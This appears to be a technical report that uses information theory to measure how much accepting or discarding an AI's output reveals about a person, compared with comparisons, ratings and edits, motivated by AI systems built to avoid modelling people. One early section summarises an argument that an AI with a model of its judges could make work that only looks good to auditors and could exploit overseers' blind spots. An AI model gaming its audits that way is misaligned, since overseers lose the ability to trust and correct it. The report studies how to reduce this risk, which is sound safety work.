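# How much accepting or discarding an AI's output reveals, compared with comparisons, ratings and edits

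## The question, the four kinds of feedback, and how information is measured

People reveal something about what they want from an AI system when they use an output, discard it, prefer it to another, rate it or edit it. Developers collect these responses to train AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers a system towards outputs people prefer, usually relies on choices between two outputs. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) consider such choices a very limited way for people to express themselves. They want richer feedback, so that systems can learn more from people.

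Some designers instead want an AI that solves technical problems while learning as little as possible about the people it works for. Such a system still has to give its work to somebody, who will either use it or not, and that decision reveals a little about the person. Information theory can measure how small this amount of information is relative to what a comparison, a rating or an edit would reveal.

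### Restricted solvers and the case for them

A restricted solver is an AI built to solve problems in one domain, such as structural engineering or pure mathematics, while holding as little information about people as possible. Developers can already withhold a subject from a model by leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. A list of forbidden terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier judged many of those, using less than one percent of the computation needed to train the model. According to a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models trained on the filtered data, with 6.9 billion parameters, did not acquire the targeted knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered single tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole documents,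 and aimed to remove medicine from a model while leaving biology in place. Neither experiment tried to remove knowledge of people, which is far more diffuse than medicine and appears in almost any text a person has written.

Filtering also stops when training ends. Once the solver is deployed, each time an engineer uses or discards one of its proposals, that choice reveals some of the information that the filter had kept out.

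The argument for wanting such a system at all comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. They separate what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. Those procedures measure approval, or what looks good to someone with limited time and knowledge. They use "human model" to mean a model of the judging procedures. One of their examples is an accurate machine-learned model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. A learner would build something close to that from a long record of outputs used and discarded, so their worry applies even to feedback as minimal as using or discarding an output.

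Their first reason concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs the mass transit system of a new city. Its developers try it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system knows about transport and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has a model of what people approve, the design may look good because it suits the judges, and the judges have no independent measure to catch the difference. Kumar and Garrabrant put the point in the language of information theory: human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. They compare a student who has studied the material with one who has studied past tests. The second student's score says less about knowledge of the subject, and less still as the score rises. (Developers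 who reject bad designs and repair the system also select, between versions, for whatever passes the audit, though the essay treats that pressure as weaker.)

The second reason is that a first powerful system may deviate from its intended design because of bugs. Kumar and Garrabrant expect such deviations to do less harm when the system's knowledge shares little information with human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which is less harmful if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human wishes. A good psychological model of people would also help a faulty system predict its overseers' mistakes and the loopholes they will miss. And a system that accurately encodes somebody's values, and cares about them, gives third parties something to threaten. They add two more speculative concerns, that detailed models of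 people might themselves deserve moral consideration and that these models might contain agent-like parts with their own aims, though they consider the added risk from such parts small.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present any of this as decisive. Information about what people want also makes a system useful, and without it someone else has to turn a vague need into an exact specification. They concede that complete isolation is hard to achieve, because even a task that seems unrelated to people contains some information about the human purposes behind it. The task description for a transit system, for example, contains information about its human passengers, and an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever devised it.

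That concession is in tension with another of their conclusions, that human modelling is best done either very well or not at all. If a little information always gets through, "not at all" has to mean "below some amount", and the essay doesn't specify the amount. It uses mutual information as a way of thinking but never computes it. We would need to compute it to tell whether a restricted solver can safely be given data on which of its outputs people used.

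### The four kinds of feedback

An *acceptance signal* records only whether a single output was used or discarded. It doesn't include the reason or how close the decision was.

In this report, a *comparison* is only a person's choice of the better of two outputs. Many data-collection interfaces also ask how strongly the person prefers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point and eight-point scales for this, and reports that developers often reduce the answers to a bare choice before training on them. Some definitions also allow a tie, including the one in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues six types of feedback.

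A *rating* is a score that a person gives to one output on a fixed scale. Metz and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and mention a two-valued score as the other common choice. The two-valued score, thumbs up or thumbs down, resembles an acceptance signal, and the two are interchangeable for some calculations. But people give a thumbs-up when asked for their opinion, and it can mean different things coming from different evaluators, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. An acceptance signal is a by-product of someone doing their work, and that person may use a mediocre output because they have a deadline that day.

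An *edit* is a person's changed version of an output, seen together with the original. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, represent it as a context x (the request, plus documents and settings around it), a response y from the system, and the user's version y′. When the user changes nothing, y′ equals y and they call the edit empty. They observe that one edit contains several simpler kinds of feedback. The new text is an example of what the user wanted, the change implies that the user prefers y′ to y, and the distance between the two texts measures how far the system fell short.

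### Entropy, mutual information and the response model

The bit came into use as a unit of information in the 1940s, when communication engineers following Claude Shannon began to ask how much a channel could carry before asking how to build the equipment. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) retell that history to apply the unit to learning agents. They note that an ordinary agent uses bits as a means to reward, so it should weigh the effort of acquiring a particular bit against its value. A restricted solver must also count any bit about the person as a drawback, even when the bit takes no effort to collect and would improve the next answer.

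Write θ for the *hidden preference*: whatever it is about the person's wants that the learner does not know and the feedback bears on. The learner starts with a probability p(θ) for each possibility. The *entropy* of θ is the average number of bits needed to settle which possibility is true:

H(θ) = − Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

One bit is the entropy of two equally likely possibilities, and each doubling of the number of equally likely possibilities adds another bit. If the learner is 90 percent sure of one of two possibilities, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because there is less left to find out.

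Feedback Y reduces this uncertainty, and *mutual information* is the average size of the reduction:

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y)

Here H(θ | Y) is the average entropy that remains once the learner has seen the feedback. The same quantity can be computed from the other end, as

I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ)

which is how unpredictable the answer is to the learner, less the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew θ exactly. The second form is often the easier one to work with. It also gives a ceiling at once: feedback can never reveal more than its own entropy, so a signal with two possible values reveals at most 1 bit, however rich the preferences behind it.

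Both forms need a *response model*, the assumed rule p(y | θ) that gives the probability of each answer for each possible hidden preference. Suppose a client wants a bracket in either steel or aluminium, with equal probability, and answers a direct question correctly 90 percent of the time. (Perhaps the client misreads the form now and then.) Before the answer the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty. After the answer "steel" it puts 0.9 on steel and 0.1 on aluminium, and what remains is

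−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The answer "aluminium" leaves the same amount of uncertainty, so the question yields about 0.53 bits. With a client who is right 75 percent of the time, it yields 0.19 bits, and with one who answers at random, it yields zero, although the question and the two possible answers are the same in all three cases. The number of bits a kind of feedback provides therefore depends on the response model and on what the learner believed beforehand, and a change in either can alter it a good deal.

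For restricted solvers in particular, it is important to separate information about the person from information about the task. If a bracket would snap under its load, every client discards it, so a learner that already knows it would snap learns nothing about this client from the rejection. *Information about the person* is what a signal reveals about the person's wants beyond what the facts of the task already settle. If F stands for those facts, this is I(θ; Y | F), the mutual information between the preference θ and the feedback Y for a learner that already knows F.

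### Every kind of feedback as a choice

To set four kinds of feedback side by side, one needs response models of a common form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply one. They treat anything a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options C, which the person may see laid out or may only have in mind. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, so that one can ask how good it is. If r is the reward, a number for how much the person values a behaviour, then the probability that the person picks option c follows the Boltzmann rule:

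P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The denominator sums over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and becomes certain to choose the option with the highest reward as β grows without limit. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β times the difference in reward, and a product of about 2.2 gives the 90 percent reliability of the client above. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that people settle for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The derivation then uses the probability distribution that adds no further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

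The learner then updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier probability for each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to sum to one.

In this scheme the kinds of feedback differ above all in the size of C.

| Kind of feedback | Options the person chooses among | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
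| Acceptance signal | Use the output, or discard it | 2 |
| Comparison | The first output, or the second | 2 |
| Rating | The points of the scale | 10 on a ten-point scale |
| Edit | Every version the person could have produced | Usually enormous |

The last column only sets a ceiling. Someone who gives every output an 8 out of 10 has ten options and reveals nothing.

Jeon and colleagues' catalogue has no entry for using or discarding a finished piece of work. The closest entries are the off switch, where the options are to stop the robot or to do nothing, and reward and punishment, where they are +1 and −1. Because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, Jeon and colleagues take a punishment to mean that the person preferred the behaviour they had expected to the one they got, rather than treating it as a low score. A discarded output is naturally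 read in a similar way, as a sign that the person preferred whatever they would otherwise have, perhaps their own draft or another attempt by the system. The learner cannot see that alternative and has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about an unseen set of options can lead to worse inferences. In a comparison, the learner sees both options and does not have to guess.

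The size of the set can also depend on how the learner interprets the feedback. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to treat a physical correction. One treats it as a choice among all the corrections the person could have made, and the other keeps only the fact that the improved version beat the original. The set has a great many options under the first interpretation and two under the second, even though the person did the same thing.

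Even the choice of which feedback to give is informative on this account. A person who switches a robot off has also decided against correcting it. Similarly, an engineer who discards a design they could have edited reveals more to the learner than one who could only accept or discard it. A designer who wants feedback to carry little information therefore has some reason to offer people only those two options.

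Jeon and colleagues decide what kind of feedback a robot should ask for next by computing the expected information gain of each kind, which is the mutual information (defined above) between the person's choice and the reward. In their test environments, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later.

### Sixteen designs on a line

A single small example allows a direct count for all four kinds of feedback. An engineer needs a bracket, and a restricted solver can design sixteen that all carry the load. Position 1 on a line is the cheapest and heaviest, position 16 the lightest and most expensive, and the fourteen others lie between them in even steps. The hidden preference θ is the engineer's ideal trade-off between cost and weight. To begin with, the solver regards all sixteen positions as equally likely, so

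H(θ) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits

Physics determines which designs work, and all sixteen do, so whatever the solver learns from the engineer's response is information about the engineer.

The solver proposes a design at some position d, and the engineer accepts any design within one step of the ideal, θ. An engineer whose ideal is 8 accepts designs 7, 8 and 9 and discards the rest. At either end of the line, only two designs are close enough, so an engineer whose ideal is 1 accepts designs 1 and 2. In the response model, the probability of acceptance is 1 when d is within one step of θ, and 0 otherwise.

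This strict rule is a limiting case of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a design loses one unit of reward for each step away from the ideal, and discarding it leaves the engineer with a fallback worth −1.5, about as good as a design one and a half steps off. As β grows without limit, the engineer accepts at a distance of 0 or 1 and discards at 2 or more, as above. A less consistent engineer with β = 2 would accept a perfect design 95 percent of the time, a design one step off 73 percent of the time and a design two steps off 27 percent of the time. The strict rule simplifies the arithmetic but makes each answer look more informative than it usually is, because real people waver around the threshold.

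## What one accepted or discarded output reveals

### The ceiling on a yes-or-no answer

Suppose the solver proposes design 8, near the middle of the line. Under the strict rule the engineer accepts it only if their ideal is 7, 8 or 9, so the solver expects an acceptance with probability 3/16. An acceptance would leave three possible ideals out of sixteen. Three equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1.6 bits, so the solver would have learned 2.4 of the original 4 bits. A discard would leave thirteen possibilities, with an entropy of 3.7 bits, and the solver would have learned only 0.3. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the mutual information:

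(3/16) × 2.42 + (13/16) × 0.30 ≈ 0.70 bits

A general formula follows from the second form of mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | θ). Under the strict rule, a learner that knew θ could predict the response with certainty, so the second term is zero. What remains is the entropy of the response, which depends only on the probability p of an acceptance:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The surprise of an acceptance is −log₂ p, the surprise of a discard is −log₂(1 − p), and H(p) is their average, weighted by probability. If the engineer might respond differently to the same output, the entropy from that inconsistency is subtracted from H(p). The average information in an acceptance signal therefore cannot exceed H(p) under any response model.

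| Probability of acceptance | Average, H(p) | If accepted | If discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 3/16 (design 8) | 0.70 bits | 2.4 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits | 0.001 bits |

Accepting or discarding an output reveals at most 1 bit on average, but a single response can reveal much more. If the solver thinks that only one engineer in a thousand would use some odd design, and this engineer uses it, the solver gains up to 10 bits from that one response. A designer who relies on the average will be right about most clients but will badly underestimate how much a response from an unusual client can reveal.

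MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, arrives at the same function, H, by counting. There are roughly 2^(N·H(r/N)) ways to arrange r acceptances among N decisions. If a person accepts 100 of 1,000 proposals, specifying which ones takes about 464 bits, or 0.46 bits per decision.

The p in the formula is the learner's forecast for one proposal, and a long-run acceptance rate can be a poor substitute. Suppose an engineer accepts half of all proposals, but the solver can sort them beforehand into those with a 95 percent chance of acceptance and those with a 5 percent chance. Using the overall rate gives a ceiling of 1 bit per response, but the true ceiling is 0.29 bits.

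The same curve limits a common way of training language models, in which the model makes a long attempt at a problem and receives one verdict at the end, right or wrong. Suppose the model must find one correct word among 100,000 and guesses at random. Showing it the correct word supplies 16.6 bits, while marking its guess right or wrong supplies only about 0.0002 bits on average, because the verdict is almost certain to be "wrong". The verdict comes close to a full bit only when the model is right about half the time. Similarly, a solver learns little about its client from each discard if nearly all its proposals fail, and little from each acceptance if nearly all succeed. But a verdict can still reveal more than half a bit at any acceptance probability from about 11 to 89 percent, which probably covers a good deal of ordinary professional work.

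How close a response comes to the maximum of 1 bit also depends on the kind of preference the solver is uncertain about. Suppose that instead of an ideal, the engineer has a hidden cost limit that is equally likely to lie at any of the sixteen positions, and accepts every design that does not exceed it. Design 9 is within the limit in eight cases and too expensive in the other eight, so the response yields exactly 1 bit. No single proposal could yield that much about the ideal point, because the engineer accepts at most three designs and the solver has to search for that small region. Design 1, at the end of the line, would yield only 0.54 bits about the ideal point.

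### Errors and unread proposals

People sometimes discard what they meant to use, or use what they should have discarded. The simplest model of such errors reverses the intended answer with probability α, whichever answer it was. Communication engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. Someone who knew θ would still face the uncertainty of the reversal, so H(Y | θ) = H(α), and

I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(α) ≤ 1 − H(α)

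since a two-valued response has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Roughan (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives this derivation. If 10 percent of answers flip, at most 0.53 bits remain, the same as for the client who chose between steel and aluminium and was right 90 percent of the time.

The same errors remove about half of the information in the response to design 8. They raise the chance of an acceptance from 3/16 to 1/4, and the entropy of the response from 0.70 to 0.81 bits. The response is harder to predict, but 0.47 of those 0.81 bits are noise, and only 0.34 concern the engineer's ideal. An acceptance now gives the solver 0.82 bits instead of 2.4, because almost a third of acceptances are mistakes. Wavering near the boundary loses less information than errors that can occur anywhere. The less consistent engineer from the previous section, with β = 2, reveals 0.43 bits by responding to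 design 8.

In practice, errors are often lopsided. People seldom use a design by accident, but they leave many proposals unopened, and an acceptance signal doesn't distinguish these from rejected ones. Suppose the engineer reads only half of what the solver sends, and the solver accounts for this. An acceptance of design 8 still gives 2.4 bits, because the engineer would use it only after reading and liking it. But that acceptance is now half as likely, and a discard gives 0.04 bits instead of 0.30, so the average falls from 0.70 to 0.26 bits. If the software also logs whether the engineer opened the file, the solver can ignore unread proposals, and the average rises to 0.35 bits. The log is an extra signal about the engineer, and designers could add it without thinking of it as feedback.

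### Unknown standards and unseen alternatives

So far the solver has been given the maximum distance from the ideal that the engineer will accept, but usually it wouldn't have this information. Suppose half of all engineers accept designs within one step of their ideal, and the other half accept anything within three steps. The response to design 8 yields 0.84 bits about the ideal, averaged over the two kinds of engineer, if the solver is given which kind is responding. Without that information, the response yields 0.65 bits, because an acceptance might come from a strict engineer with a nearby ideal or a tolerant one with an ideal further off.

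When the solver doesn't know a person's tolerance, each response is harder to interpret but no less revealing, because the tolerance is also part of what the person wants. The response to design 8 carries 0.90 bits about the ideal and the tolerance together, more than the 0.84 bits it carried when the solver knew the tolerance. The uncertainty is therefore not the gain it appears to be for anyone who wants a restricted solver.

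A similar problem arises in radio, where a cheap receiver may record only whether a signal is above or below a threshold. The 2016 paper *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* examines what happens when that threshold is uncertain. It finds that when the signal is weak, the uncertainty has no effect on the estimate of how much the channel weakens the signal. At medium strength, the uncertainty can add considerable error, particularly when the threshold is far from zero.

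A wrong guess about the alternative is worse than uncertainty about the standard. Under the strict rule, we assumed that an engineer who discards a design falls back on something worth −1.5. Suppose the engineer's ideal is 8, but they already have a draft worth −0.5, so they discard design 9, which is worth −1. A solver that still assumes a fallback worth −1.5 would wrongly rule out 8, along with 9 and 10. More responses of the same kind would make it more confident in the mistake.

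The engineer may also discard a design because of a fact about it that the solver does not know. Suppose the solver gives even odds that design 8 will carry the load, and the engineer tests it before deciding. The chance of acceptance drops to 3/32, and the entropy of the response is 0.45 bits. About 0.10 bits of this is information about whether the design holds, and the other 0.35 is information about the person. On hard technical problems, a solver often cannot tell whether its output is correct, so a larger share of the information it gets from acceptance signals would be technical than on matters of taste.

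### Reducing a graded judgement to yes or no

An engineer's opinion of a design may be more finely graded than "use" or "discard". Suppose the opinion is a number X, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean θ and standard deviation σ. The hidden preference is now θ, and the engineer accepts the design when X exceeds a threshold c. How much evidence about θ does the learner lose by seeing only the decision instead of X?

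For a learner refining an estimate of θ, the information in one answer can be measured by its Fisher information, which is how sharply the probabilities of the possible answers change when θ changes slightly. With n independent answers, the smallest variance an estimate can reach in the long run is 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information of one answer. Observing the number X itself would give a Fisher information of 1/σ².

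For the decision, write z = (θ − c)/σ. The probability of acceptance is q = Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. As θ rises, q rises at the rate q′ = φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The logarithm of the probability changes at the rate q′/q for an acceptance and −q′/(1 − q) for a discard. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these rates:

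q · (q′/q)² + (1 − q) · (q′/(1 − q))² = q′² / (q(1 − q))

Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share that survives the reduction to yes or no:

φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

With the threshold at the mean (z = 0), the height squared is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or 64 percent. It falls to 44 percent when the threshold is one standard deviation away, 13 percent at two and 1.5 percent at three. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no way of turning the number into a single bit preserves a share larger than 2/π.

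A yes-or-no answer can keep 64 percent of what an exact number reveals about an average because most of the number's decimal places are noise, and a well-placed threshold discards little else. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) expresses the loss as a sample size, with about 157 yes-or-no answers estimating an average as precisely as 100 exact numbers. In one of its examples, a business wants to know its clients' average income and asks each client a single yes-or-no question to keep the figures confidential. This gives each client some privacy, and the business loses surprisingly little precision about the average. If one engineer gave all 157 answers, the average would be that engineer's own preference.

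The learner needs to put the threshold near θ, the quantity it is trying to find. Kipnis and Duchi prove that a learner that can adjust the threshold reaches the 2/π limit in the long run, and that a single adjustment is enough. If every threshold has to be fixed in advance, no method reaches the limit for all values of θ. The gap between adjustable and fixed thresholds can be large when the learner also doesn't know the spread σ. For one bell-shaped distribution in *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025), the squared error with adjustable thresholds is at best 21 percent above what the exact numbers allow, and with fixed thresholds it is nearly three times as large. A solver that uses earlier responses to choose its proposals is in effect adjusting the threshold, so a designer could limit what it learns by preventing this.

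The 64 percent figure applies only when the learner's estimate is already roughly right and the judgement has one dimension. A learner whose initial uncertainty about θ is ten times the noise would gain 3.3 bits from an exact number but at most 1 bit from a yes or no. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for judgements with several dimensions, such as cost, weight, appearance and ease of repair. If each dimension has the same independent Gaussian noise, a message of B bits carries a total Fisher information of at most 2 ln 2 · B/σ², or 1.39/σ² for one bit, however many dimensions there are. Exact numbers for twenty dimensions would carry 20/σ², so a yes or no would keep at most 7 percent of that information.

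### Single and follow-up price questions

Economists have used yes-or-no answers for decades to estimate what people would pay for things without a market price, such as the protection of a wetland. In this method, called contingent valuation, an interviewer names a price and the respondent agrees to pay it or refuses. The researchers choose the price, so they know the threshold for acceptance, which makes the answers easier to interpret than most acceptance signals.

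Even so, single answers have proved weak evidence. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, re-analysed 120 data sets in which each person answered one such question, with an average of 433 respondents. In 22 percent of the comparisons between prices, the share of people who agreed rose with the price. A standard statistical model gave a negative average value in 18 percent of the data sets, and in another 13 data sets the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Sampling error and poorly chosen prices each explain part of this. When many people still agree to the highest price, the data don't show how much more they would have paid. Larger samples reduced the problems. These surveys also pooled many people's answers, whereas a solver that works for one engineer can use only that engineer's responses.

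Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, proposed asking respondents about a second price, higher if they agreed to the first and lower if they refused it. They proved that the two answers together give more precise estimates in large samples, and found a very substantial gain in precision in a survey of Californians about wetlands in the San Joaquin Valley. Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, add that the first prices in that survey were far from the best, and that the second question compensated for this.

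Cooper and colleagues also compare the two formats with ideally placed prices. They measure information by the determinant of the information matrix, which reflects precision about both the middle and the spread of what people would pay. In common units, it rises from 0.051 with one question to 0.287 with two. The determinant grows with the square of the number of respondents, so adding the follow-up raises it about as much as having 2.4 times as many people. Asking one person two questions is therefore more informative than asking two people one question each, because the second price depends on the first answer.

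That calculation assumes that people answer the second question as they would have answered it alone. Cooper and colleagues tested the format on 400 visitors leaving a nature reserve in Sicily, asking whether they would pay a given entrance fee and then asking about a second price. Using only the first answers, they estimated an average value of 9,167 lire, with a standard error of 281. Adding the second answers lowered the estimate to 7,954 lire and made it less precise, with a standard error of 798.

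Earlier researchers had suggested several reasons why people's second answers might not fit their first. Someone who agreed to the first price may see a higher one as an unfair increase. Someone who refused it may suspect that a cheaper offer is for something inferior. Or people may take the second price as a sign that bargaining has begun, in which case refusing is a sensible way to bring the price down. An engineer who notices that the solver responds to discards has a similar reason to discard a good design, and a solver that treats that discard as evidence of a bad design would learn something false.

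Cooper and colleagues tried to remove the surprise of a second price by telling another 400 visitors the range of possible prices at the start, and asking about the second price only when the first answer had not already settled whether the visitor would pay it. The follow-up answers then reduced the standard error from 691 to 422 lire. The experiment could not show whether the advance warning had made the answers more consistent or whether the format relied less on second answers.

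## What one comparison reveals

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, the same maximum as accepting or discarding an output. The two signals differ in what that bit describes and in how easily the learner can arrange to get all of it.

### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

Two response models for comparisons are in common use. Both give each option i a number λᵢ for its worth to the person, and in both the chance of choosing i over j depends only on the difference λᵢ − λⱼ. In the Bradley–Terry model it is

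P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ)))

or, writing π for exp(λ), πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). An option with three times the π of its rival wins three times out of four. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options, and λ is β times the reward.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had reached a close relative in the 1920s by thinking about how people judge. Each option makes an impression, equal to its worth plus some random noise, and the person picks whichever impression is stronger. If the noise is Gaussian, then in suitable units

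P(i beats j) = Φ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

where Φ is again the area under the bell curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, point out that noise with an extreme-value distribution leads from the same story to Bradley–Terry, and that in practice the two fitted models are usually very similar. Ernst Zermelo first published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928, for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers have since used such models to place student essays, cold-brew coffees and images taken by spacecraft on a scale, according to *Comparative judgement as a research tool*.

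### The private standard cancels out

Write s for the worth of whatever the person would otherwise have, and r(x) for the worth of output x. Under the Boltzmann rule, the chances of accepting x and of preferring x to y are

P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − s)))

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

An acceptance is therefore a comparison with s in place of the second output. When the person compares two outputs, s doesn't affect the answer. Someone in a hurry who would use almost anything gives the same answer as someone with exacting standards, as long as they rank the two outputs the same way. Questionnaire designers use comparisons for this reason. Some respondents tend to agree with every statement, and *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* cites many studies in which comparisons removed that bias, because nobody can endorse both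 items in a pair.

In the bracket example, a solver that did not know whether the engineer tolerated one step or three learned only 0.65 bits about the engineer's ideal from the response to design 8. A comparison of designs 8 and 9 yields exactly 1 bit about the ideal whichever tolerance the engineer has, but nothing about the tolerance itself, so the result is mixed for a restricted solver.

### Four comparisons for sixteen positions

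If the person answers consistently, a yes-or-no question gives H(p) bits, where p is the probability of a yes, so a question with even odds reveals the most. On the line of sixteen designs, no proposal has more than a 3/16 chance of acceptance, so the first response gives at most 0.70 bits. A comparison can easily have even odds. For example, a person whose ideal is 8 or lower prefers design 8 to design 9, and a person whose ideal is 9 or higher prefers design 9.

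Suppose the ideal is position 11 of 16. The engineer prefers 9 over 8, which leaves positions 9 through 16. They then prefer 12 over 13, which leaves 9 through 12. Preferring 11 over 10 leaves 11 and 12, and preferring 11 over 12 leaves only 11. These four comparisons of adjacent designs reveal all 4 bits of the hidden preference. A solver that can only propose designs and see whether each is used or discarded needs up to six proposals.

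Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, study the same search in several dimensions. Items and the person's ideal are points in a space, and the person tends to prefer the nearer item. Each comparison then cuts the space along the plane halfway between two items and shows on which side the ideal probably lies. If the ideal starts out equally likely to be anywhere in a unit cube of d dimensions, the average squared error after i comparisons cannot fall below

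d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

Halving the smallest possible typical error therefore takes two more answers with two dimensions and twenty more with twenty dimensions. The bound depends only on each answer carrying at most 1 bit, so it also applies to acceptance signals.

### Questions a person can answer

Even odds are not enough, because a choice between two identical designs also has even odds, and the answer reveals nothing. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that a popular rule for choosing comparisons had this flaw. Under it, the best possible question was to show the same option twice. In their milder example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

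They recommend maximising mutual information instead, which favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. In their user study, people found these questions easier.

In the bracket example, the choice of which designs to compare can nearly double the information gained from the less consistent engineer (β = 2). Designs 8 and 9 always differ by one step in their distance from the ideal, so this engineer picks the better one 88 percent of the time and the comparison yields 0.47 bits. That is only slightly more than the 0.43 bits from using or discarding design 8. Designs 4 and 13 split the sixteen ideals at the same place, but for most ideals one is much closer than the other, so comparing them yields 0.93 bits. An acceptance signal leaves less room for such gains, because the learner controls only one of the two options the engineer weighs.

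Roboticists think even a well-chosen comparison reveals little. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation and looks for ways to choose questions that make up for it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), a robot first works out which aspects of a task a person's demonstrations left unclear, such as how close it may carry hot coffee to someone. It then asks the person to compare two movements that differ in that respect. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 percent when the robot asked few questions. To do this, the robot must keep a record of what it does not yet know about the person, which a restricted solver should not have.

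### Choosing among more than two options

With more than two options, the general Boltzmann rule replaces Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues show that a rule of this form follows from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that, in effect, the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available.

Choosing the best of K options reveals at most log₂ K bits. An engineer who picks the best of designs 2, 7, 10 and 15 reveals 2 bits by showing which quarter of the line of sixteen designs contains the ideal one. Picking from all sixteen reveals the full 4 bits in one answer, but requires the engineer to do the searching.

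People get near that ceiling only if they can tell the options apart. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner that looks for a nearly best option among n by showing k at a time and seeing only the winner, under the noisy choice rule above. The number of rounds it needs grows at the same rate however large k is, so showing larger groups doesn't improve that rate over showing pairs. Having people rank several of the options does help. An interface that shows ten drafts and records the favourite may therefore reveal much less than log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per choice, particularly once all ten are good.

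### From sixteen positions to 1,024

Now suppose the line has 1,024 positions, so the hidden preference has 10 bits of entropy. Ten comparisons of adjacent designs find the ideal, because each one halves the number of positions left. If the solver instead learns only whether a design is accepted, and designs within one step of the ideal are accepted, each discard rules out at most three positions. The solver may then need up to 342 proposals to locate the ideal, and about 173 on average if it works along the line.

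That gap arises because the engineer accepts only a narrow range. If the range were wider, each discard would rule out more, and once the engineer accepted a proposal, the solver could find the ideal by testing where the range ends.

| Hidden preference, among 1,024 positions | Accept-or-discard proposals needed, at worst |
|---|---|
| An ideal, with a tolerance of 1 step | 342 |
| An ideal, with a tolerance of 10 steps | 53 |
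| An ideal, with a tolerance of 100 steps | 12 |
| A cost limit | 10 |

In the last row, acceptance signals reveal as much as any yes-or-no question could. If the engineer uses design 513, every cheaper design is acceptable too, and if they discard it, every more expensive one is also unacceptable. Each answer shows whether half of the remaining designs are acceptable, so binary search works, as it does for finding the highest price a buyer will pay.

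Wang and Dughmi (2026) generalize this contrast between a limit and an ideal in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. A learner can find a threshold to within an error of ε by asking a number of yes-or-no questions proportional to log(1/ε). No method achieves this for an interval that may be arbitrarily short, even if the learner can ask about any point. If only one of n points is acceptable, the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them.

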